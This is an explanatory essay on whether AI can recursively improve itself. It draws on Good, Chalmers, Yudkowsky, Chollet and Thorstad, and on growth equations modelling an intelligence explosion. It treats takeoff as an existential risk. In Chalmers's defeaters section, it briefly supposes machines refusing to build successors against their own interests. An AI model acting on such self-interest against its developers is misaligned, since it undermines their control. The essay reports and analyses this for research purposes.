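# Whether intelligence can bootstrap itself, and what follows for risk while it is poorly understood

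## The question, its origin and the concepts it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve themselves, or build successors that do the same in turn, with or without human help. It is a form of bootstrapping, which means using a capacity to improve that same capacity, so that each gain helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea for machines in 1965. Since then, philosophers, economists and AI companies have argued about whether the process would stall, continue at an ordinary pace or become an "intelligence explosion", in which capability grows at an increasing rate. The dispute bears on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, because some people think humanity should prepare for an explosion before anyone knows whether one is possible.

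### An exchange in October 2014

A compact version of that argument appeared in October 2014 in an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one of the group's weekly posts, summarised the definition of superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The group's announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, said that posts would appear on the discussion forum LessWrong every Monday from 15 September, on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI according to The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), hosted the group.

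Grace remarked that ambiguities around the word "intelligence" often complicate discussions of superintelligence. Grace also asked what a reader has to assume about intelligence to accept Bostrom's arguments, such as whether it has to be a single thing.

One participant answered that it was enough to assume only that people will not come to understand intelligence much better without trying to create it, whether by reverse engineering, writing code or emulating brains in software. The participant argued that, while understanding remains at an early stage, it is safest to assume that intelligence is a capacity, or a set of capacities, that "can be used to bootstrap itself", because some 10⁵² possible future lives are at stake. On this view, even someone fairly confident that intelligence cannot bootstrap itself should act as if it could. The participant appealed to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule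 of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

Another participant rejected the starting assumption, writing that people have learned a great deal about agriculture without first having to make an artificial photosynthetic cell.

The first participant asked the objector to spell out the analogy, then restated the original position in different terms. The participant worried about worlds where learning about intelligence leads more people to try to create it, because creating it now looks feasible, or because they are curious or want power. In those worlds, people discover what intelligence can do only after the risk has gone up. The extra learning will look wise in hindsight if the discovery is reassuring, but few people may survive if it is not.

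### Good's argument

The bootstrapping argument in this exchange goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage with this proviso included. The philosopher Chalmers later formalized the argument in *The Singularity*.

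Good predicted that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but he was wrong about the date. According to the paper's abstract, he also thought people needed to know more about the human brain or human thought before they could design one. The participant of 2014 took the opposite view, that trying to build was the way to gain understanding.

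In *SRG 4*, the reading group's thread from early October 2014, someone tested Good's reasoning by replacing "machine" with "person". In that version, a person who far surpassed everyone else at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at improving people, and so could produce still better people, and so on. One reply was that no one would have the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. Another was that an ultraintelligent wasp might outdo all other wasps in every intellectual respect and still be unable to invent a simple computing machine, let alone a greater intelligence.

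The wasp shows that being the best at something doesn't guarantee being good enough at it to take the next step, and Good's definition leaves this out. Good's machine does avoid the wasp's difficulty once. People, who are by definition worse designers, have already built the machine, so it is reasonable to expect that it could build something better. But the definition doesn't specify how much better, or whether the second improvement is harder to find than the first.

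### Starting, speeding up and stopping

People who disagree about recursive self-improvement are often answering different questions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that writers use the term for several different ideas, and distinguish between a feedback loop, the automation of research, a self-sustaining acceleration and an explosion. The three main questions are whether the loop can start, whether it accelerates and how far it goes.

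Recursive self-improvement is easy to start if the term is defined loosely. A lathe can cut the parts for a more accurate lathe, and Cunningham and colleagues allow that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement in a similar way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term just as broadly, including cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that standard, the feedback loop has already started. AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts this as a version of the loop already in operation.

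Under a stricter standard, the procedure that produces the improvements must itself improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes each round of improvement with three ingredients: a target that changes, feedback on how well the target is doing, and an "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies the changes. If engineers run the same training procedure on a coding system ten times and it writes better code each time, the target has improved but the improver has not. Liu and colleagues call the process recursive when the improver is among the things that improve, and they warn that a better system is not necessarily a better improver.

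Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI's contribution alone is enough to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in the human workforce, the stock of chips or any other outside input. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, and on this point they disagree with Good's "unquestionably". If each new idea is harder to find than the last, automated research may only keep progress steady, or progress may slow. Shortages of data, or of chips for experiments, could have the same effect. In September 2026 they roughly calculated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening.

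The kind of progress that feeds back also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output that each unit of computing power yields on the tasks AI already performs. A gain in efficiency works like adding more artificial researchers, but it doesn't directly help with tasks that none of them can do.

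In some equations for the loop, capability reaches infinity on a definite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Growth would flatten at some limit, as an animal population's growth does when it runs short of room, but that limit could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve and say that nobody knows where it would start to flatten. A sharp but brief acceleration could therefore leave machines only somewhat better than before, and a loop that never accelerated could still make them far more capable, given enough decades.

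### One capacity or many

A capacity is an ability to do some kind of thing, which a person has even when not using it. A sleeping pianist, for example, still has the ability to play the piano. Grace's question was partly whether "intelligence" names one such ability or several, and the participants in 2014 disagreed. Some pointed to the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, which suggests a common factor. Others thought that describing intelligence required a list of numbers rather than one.

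*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the word "intelligence" with "strength". Calling someone strong does not imply that they have a single substance called strength. The word is useful only because grip strength, arm strength and the ability to win fights tend to go together. Whether the abilities called intelligence also go together is an empirical question, and the answer for people may not hold for machines, whose abilities have a different origin.

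Earlier machines gave little sign of a common factor. Programs had mastered chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without being good at much else. For that reason, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay written before today's language models, suggested that the concept of general intelligence was too simple. Language models have weakened that point, since a single model can translate, write programs and do mathematics. But their abilities are still uneven. An international expert review, summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026, found that models excelled in complex settings but failed at tasks as simple as counting objects. Models have since produced remarkable results, including, according to Genewein and colleagues, a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time.

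The loop can run on just the particular abilities that go into making AI systems, so intelligence does not have to be one thing. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which are used to find better algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and they consider a case in which only the narrow ones accelerate. Gains in AI design would have to spread to other abilities to produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which surpasses people in almost every field.

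### How developers make a model

The relevant abilities are those of an AI laboratory. A current model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. Programmers write a training program that runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The network's skill at a task such as translating a sentence lies in the resulting weights, not in rules written by the programmers.

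*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first collect data and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model. Developers may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Finally, developers add software that lets the model use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Making a leading system from scratch cost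 hundreds of millions of dollars at the time of the report.

Developers already use synthetic data, generated by algorithms or simulations, to reduce the human labour in post-training. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that current models are already producing better training data for their successors. In distillation, a common technique, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This spreads ability cheaply but, according to the review, cannot directly advance the state of the art, because the teacher has to exist already.

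AI has gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures measure the volume of code, which may grow much faster than the knowledge of how to build a better model.

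That knowledge comes largely from experiments in which a researcher changes something in the training recipe, trains a model and compares the results. In June 2026 Claude could carry out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at deciding which problems deserved one, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic calls this weaker skill "research taste". It is part of research judgement, which also includes knowing which results to trust and when to stop. Experiments also need chips, so a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still have to ration experiments.

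Chips are the hardest part to bring inside the loop. AI has helped design them, and Genewein and colleagues cite improvements to circuits that went into production. Ord cites a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a model's computation. A gain of that sort lets existing chips do more, but somebody still has to manufacture, house and power new ones, however good the software is.

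### Which claim rests on which

Whether intelligence can bootstrap itself is a question about systems and engineering, and the answer does not depend on what anyone believes about caution. The 2014 policy requires only a real chance that bootstrapping is possible, stakes large enough to make that chance matter, and some agreement on what acting "as if" would involve, which the participant did not supply. At least by the participant's reasoning, the policy would therefore still be justified if evidence showed that bootstrapping was improbable, and only something close to a proof of impossibility would undermine it.

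How long the policy should last depends on whether people can understand intelligence before they build it. If they can learn what it is only by making it, they can end their ignorance only by doing what the policy treats as dangerous. If intelligence is more like agriculture, they can study it first and build it afterwards, and the policy becomes temporary and includes a research programme.

The participant's first statement is that understanding requires building. The second, that understanding encourages building, is an independent claim, and the agriculture example does not address it. Even if the objector is entirely right that patient study will explain intelligence, the results could still set off a rush to build. The second claim needs its own evidence that the knowledge would prompt more dangerous building than it prevents, and that the resulting machines would be dangerous, either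 because they can bootstrap or for some other reason.

Good assumed that designers would have to understand thought before they could build a machine that surpassed it. Deep learning has loosened that requirement, because developers can train a network without knowing what features it will form. If AI systems can make better AI systems by the same means, self-improvement would not require any human or machine to understand what intelligence is.

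## How a capacity could be used to improve itself

Good's argument is one paragraph long and does not explain why one improvement should lead to another. In 2010 Chalmers restated it with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

### Three premises and the exceptions to them

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He judges intelligence purely by behaviour, so his argument does not depend on whether such machines are conscious.

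Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but the language models of 2026 suggest he was too cautious.

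The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first machine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, he says, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

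The step from AI+ to AI++ is a chain. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence. AI₁ creates AI₂, which surpasses AI₁ by at least δ, then AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on until the differences add up to superintelligence. Most of this is true by definition, except for the claim that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have built. Chalmers derives this claim from what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a system's ability to design other intelligent systems increases in proportion to its intelligence. He regards the thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

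Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives. People may lose interest in building AI+ or forbid it, and the machines may decline to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because they work out that successors would be against their own interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely to prevent an explosion. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff doubted that their government would stop the work, since that would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

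A lack of ability does not count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would mean little more than that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

### Capacities that feed back and capacities that do not

The 2014 participants disagreed about whether intelligence is one thing, but Chalmers restates the argument in a way that doesn't depend on the answer. He uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is any capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war, and it has to rise when G rises far enough.

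To make this exact, let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the largest amount that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, and if the following holds among people and the systems descended from them whenever a has more G than b:

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

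Suppose the best machine people can build is 10% better than they are at designing AI. By the inequality, the best machine it can build is at least 10% better than the best one people can build, so it is at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as good as people are. After n generations, the machines are at least 1.1ⁿ times as good as people, which first exceeds 100 at n = 49. If the first machine were twice as good as its makers, seven generations would be enough. For this to happen, the inequality only has to hold within one family of designs for that many generations.

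The link between G and H can be loose. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G and a particular kind of reasoning as a possible H. Happiness is a less promising H, because there is little reason to think better designers are happier, though they might be better at creating happy systems.

Skill at chess is not self-amplifying, because playing chess better does not make a program any better at writing chess programs. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, with a later program that ran on a desktop processor. The later program was rated about 500 points higher and used about a fifth as many operations per second. Programmers made that improvement, and Deep Blue's skill at chess contributed nothing to it.

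The game of Go is a less clear-cut case. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky emphasizes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned in three days to play Go far better than any person, using only games against itself. Its progress did feed back into its training, because a stronger player is a stronger practice opponent. But engineers had fixed the learning algorithm in advance, and getting better at Go could not improve it. Yudkowsky accepts that nothing like a self-improving AI was involved.

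A learning algorithm determines how much ability a system gets from its data and computing power, so a system that designs a better algorithm can use it to train the next designer.

That is enough for a loop, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop will produce large improvements. In a 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher at Berkeley put to him. A superteacher, trained to surpass every existing teacher, would also be better at training teachers and could train still better ones, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Teachers have trained teachers for a very long time without one. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may limit what any teacher can achieve. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky adds that every newborn person has to start learning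 from scratch, whereas software can be copied. AI design therefore avoids two obstacles to a teaching explosion, the limits of the brain and the need to teach each person from scratch, though it may face others.

### How much of each gain comes back

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper treats Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment. If a system uses its intelligence to become bigger, faster or better designed, how much more intelligence does it gain, and how soon can it use that gain to improve itself again?

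He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction could sustain itself only if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to, was at least 1. In Fermi's pile k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of the products of earlier fissions. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

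Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. The example is useful because it separates two things that Chalmers's chain runs together: the size of the return and the delay before it arrives. Yudkowsky then describes three possible worlds:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Most problems demand exponentially more work for each further gain, so a system that invests an amount of work w gets back only about log(w). With w at 1,000, the first return is about 6.91. Reinvesting it raises the next return by less than 0.01.
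- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** Machines join an economy that already reinvests its inventions and grows exponentially. They speed it up gradually, and no single machine matters much.
- **Explosion (prompt k well above 1).** A system makes large gains from better software and from computing power it can obtain quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky expects the explosion, largely because of human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improvements to brains were not becoming drastically harder to find. Those improvements came from outside the brains, through a process with no intelligence. If the brains had been able to improve themselves, each gain would have sped up the next. This is decent evidence about how hard it was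 to reach human-level intelligence. Applying it beyond that level is extrapolation, and the time evolution took is a very rough measure of how much harder the problem became.

Bostrom divides the problem differently in *Superintelligence*. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out his formula before attacking it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

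Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The fraction shows that the proportionality thesis combines two claims, one about the designer and one about the problem. A machine that is twice as intelligent might supply twice the design effort and still progress more slowly than its predecessor, if the next improvement is three times as hard to find. Optimization power includes human effort too, so the fraction suits the present situation, where people and AI systems do the research together.

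Bostrom gets faster-than-exponential growth by supposing that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on the steady doubling of computing power. Thorstad objects that chipmakers kept the doubling going only by putting far more effort into research, so recalcitrance must have been rising. Bostrom also lists ways in which improvement might be easy for a time, such as simplifying the first simulated brain to speed it up, or giving a machine the contents of the Library of Congress to read. Thorstad finds these plausible but thinks they show only that a new technology improves quickly at first. Reading the Library of Congress, for example, would give the machine knowledge that humanity already has.

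### Rewriting oneself and building successors

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for, roughly, a first program that is slightly better than people at solving problems in general and starts to design better AI. In the classic picture, the program reads its own source code and replaces one routine with a better one. This makes it slightly more capable, and it then looks for the next routine to improve.

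In Chalmers's chain, each machine creates a different machine instead of rewriting itself. Both arrangements can reach the same level of capability, but a program that rewrites itself can use each gain immediately, whereas a successor takes time and money to build. Building a successor also gives people a chance to test it or refuse to fund it. A machine might also have reasons to improve itself that don't extend to creating its replacement, which is one reason Chalmers counts disinclination among his defeaters.

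Self-rewriting code is a poor description of deep learning because a neural network's ability lies in its weights, which no one can yet read like a program. A model that inspected its own weights would be unlikely to find a clumsy routine to replace. To make a fundamentally better model, it would have to improve the training recipe and carry out another long training run, as its developers do.

Some parts of a current system fit the older picture of a program rewriting its own code. The software that lets a model use tools and the programs that prepare its training data are ordinary code, which a model can rewrite in minutes. Present systems could therefore improve this code quickly, though improving the model itself would be slow.

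This weakens the case for a very fast explosion much more than the case for a self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper already counted an AI that writes a new AI, or earns money to buy more computing time, as reinvesting its intelligence. Chalmers already doubted in 2010 that programming an AI directly would succeed, and his extension premise applies unchanged to machine learning. But Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that might go from its first sustained gains to superintelligence in days or seconds, which required large improvements with almost no delay between them. If every generation needs a long training run, most of the improvement will come only after a delay.

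The delay could shrink. A more efficient training algorithm both shortens the next run and improves its result. Interpretability research, which explains a trained model's behaviour by its internal workings, might one day make it possible to edit weights deliberately. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred the general term "capability gain" and treated self-improvement as only one contributor.

### The wasp and the bootstrap fallacy

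Doubts about self-improving machines are older than deep learning. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many researchers called the idea of an indefinitely self-improving machine "the bootstrap fallacy". The field's history gave them reason for doubt. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting, named self-improvement as one of seven aspects of AI to study, but over the next half-century researchers built one learning program after another that made some progress and then stopped improving.

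Hall asks whether there is some level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a system can improve itself without limit. He points out that a system able to build its equal may not be able to build something better, let alone keep doing so. Animals provide no evidence of such an ability. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they "will never create even a chimp-level AI", however long they work at it.

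Another example of this is the wasp in the 2014 thread, which outdoes all other wasps but still can't invent a simple computing machine. Yudkowsky similarly says that mice trying to modify mice would hardly do better than chance. All three examples suggest a threshold below which being the best of one's kind doesn't help.

Yudkowsky replies that intelligence and quantity of search can partly substitute for each other. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced people after trying, on a naive estimate, between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers are far more intelligent and try far fewer designs. A machine could fall between the two, designing less well than a good computer scientist but trying many more designs. Unlike the wasp, an AI also has people trying to help it. If it is too weak to improve itself, its developers can keep improving it until it can do computer science.

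This answers the objection about the wasp, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can say that any system that stalls hadn't yet reached the threshold. Yudkowsky does set an upper limit on the threshold. He imagines a machine as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster than a person and working on many problems in parallel. If that machine can't build anything better than itself, he says, then neither can people, and an intelligence explosion is impossible. He guesses the real threshold is well below this.

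He also predicts that systems near the threshold will be rare. Without outside help, most self-improving systems should either get stuck or take off, and only a narrow band should make slow, steady progress. AI companies in 2026 report what looks like slow, steady progress, but this doesn't contradict him because people still do part of the work.

Hall ends up siding with the optimists because of how science works. Any one scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the scientific community has no obvious ceiling on what it can learn. Someone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build many of them and organise them into a scientific community. Universality would then require only human-level intelligence. I find no flaw in the step from one machine to many, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a community could keep learning for ever and still learn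 more slowly every century.

### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, gave a different reason for doubt in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that improving a mind's brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, because intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He expected that civilisation, with its books, computers and billions of people, would eventually build superhuman AI, but that a single machine, like a single person, could not build something more intelligent than itself.

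Chollet argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI uses the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule of Laplace's puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, for example, the chance of tails is 1/6. The rule will learn any bias the coin has, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. It does no better than chance on a fair coin, and a person is more general still, because a person would spot simple patterns that the rule misses, such as strict alternation. The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to worlds of pure noise, and people don't live in one. This seems to me a complete answer to Chollet's use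 of the theorem, though not to the rest of his case.

The point about culture is harder to dismiss. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, which belongs to a single mind, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that can also draw on technology. If designing AI depends mostly on techne, a more intelligent machine on its own gains less than Good supposed. Chalmers's 2012 answer is that designers can supply whatever turns out to matter, by giving a machine a robotic body or surrounding it with other intelligent systems. AI laboratories already do some of this by giving their models the same tools and written knowledge that their engineers use.

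Yudkowsky relies more on AlphaGo Zero, which overtook centuries of human skill without studying any of it. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world, as a chemist or an economist must. AI research lies somewhere between, because its experiments run on computers but can still be slow and expensive.

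Chollet and Yudkowsky come closest to a measurable disagreement over Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers were a thousand times faster but had the same computers, progress might go 50 times faster. He guesses that making the computers a thousand times faster, with the same researchers, might speed it up fivefold at most. If these guesses are even roughly right, Chollet is wrong that brains hardly matter. He is still right that something else matters too, since speeding up the researchers a thousandfold would speed up their research only fiftyfold.

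### The assumption that carries the most weight

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that improvement will then stay fast through many rounds, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. Physical limits will rule out some improvements, and a single bottleneck can limit the effect of the rest. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is eliminated and the remaining tenth is unchanged, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.

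Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that the example switches between intelligence and design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. His last objection, that Turing's machines could not design anything themselves, is decisive against the example, because a self-amplifying capacity has to pass from the designer to the thing designed.

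Yudkowsky's better reply on bottlenecks is that an intelligent system will look for a way round whatever is slowing it down, unlike a pile of uranium bricks when someone inserts a rod that absorbs their neutrons. The world economy has got round many shortages like this, but at an ordinary economic pace, so the example is better evidence for continued growth than for an explosion.

Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. This depends partly on the scale. In the usual rating system, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. But Thorstad can reply that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972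 and 2022, which few people would say. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which his argument works there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the 49th is more than a hundred times as capable as the people who started the chain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both chains start with the same first step, so someone who saw a machine build a slightly better one could not tell from that which chain was under way. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed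 that none of the 26 commentaries on his work had concentrated on it.

Chalmers also argues that even if machines never became much cleverer than people, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a machine that does in a second what took hundreds of brilliant scientists five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a machine would not need any ideas beyond the reach of a human mind, but he thinks it would still be many levels above us.

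## When repeated improvement speeds up and when it fades

Economists developed equations for when repeated improvement speeds up and when it fades, because they wanted to know whether research could keep an economy growing as good ideas became scarcer. People who study recursive self-improvement have adapted these equations into a simple test of whether AI self-improvement accelerates. The test is harder to apply, because the result depends on small differences between quantities that nobody has measured well.

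### The growth equation

Let A be the ability of the best AI system on some numerical scale. In the simplest model, the speed at which A improves depends only on A itself:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

The symbol ^ means "to the power of", k is a constant (unrelated to the k of Fermi's pile), and r is the growth exponent. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, A rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and A passes every finite level before a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1, r is 2 and time is measured in years. A then reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and 100 with about four days of the year left, and it goes to infinity as the year ends.

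To work out what r might be, one needs an account of how research produces progress. Most models of AI borrow theirs from the economist Charles Jones, who published this equation in 1995:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fixed-size team's percentage rate of progress falls by 29% every time A doubles.

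With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. Jones argued that real economies grew steadily because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

AI can supply researchers much more directly. Suppose A measures how efficiently software uses chips, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If C is the amount of computing power, then L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

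rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this becomes the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers add more to progress than the growing difficulty takes away. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) instead uses r for the ratio λ/β and tests whether it is above 1. The two tests are equivalent as long as β is positive.

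Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", since the artificial researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the model may also overestimate progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, in a model like Jones's, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

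### A worked example

In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ exceeds β by 0.1, that factor is about 0.93, so if the first doubling takes one unit of time, the next two take 0.93 and 0.87. Infinitely many doublings then fit within a total of about 15 units, at which point A becomes infinite in the model.

The table shows what happens for several values of λ − β if the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger.

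| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Date of the singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | none |
| −0.1 | 1.07 | 13.9 years | none |

The loop in the bottom row is fading, since each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, but it still improves A a thousandfold in 14 years. It is also hard to tell apart from an accelerating loop at first, because the loop with λ − β at 0.1 completes its second doubling only seven weeks before the loop at −0.1.

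### Improvement in steps

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in A immediately went back into research. In August 2026, Ord argued that this makes a singularity look much easier to reach than it is. An AI system usually has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research, so progress comes in steps. The howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI research they may last months or years.

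Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If this time never changes, there can be no singularity, no matter how large the gains are. In the earlier example with r at 2, A reached infinity after one year. If A improves in yearly steps instead, it is only 2 after one year, then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years, and is above 3 million by the fifth. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date.

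For improvement in steps, Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains to add up to an unlimited total. If the generation times don't shrink that quickly, there are only finitely many steps before any given date, each adding a finite amount. If the total gain is limited, A stays below some limit even after infinitely many steps. When both conditions hold, A passes every level by the end of that finite period.

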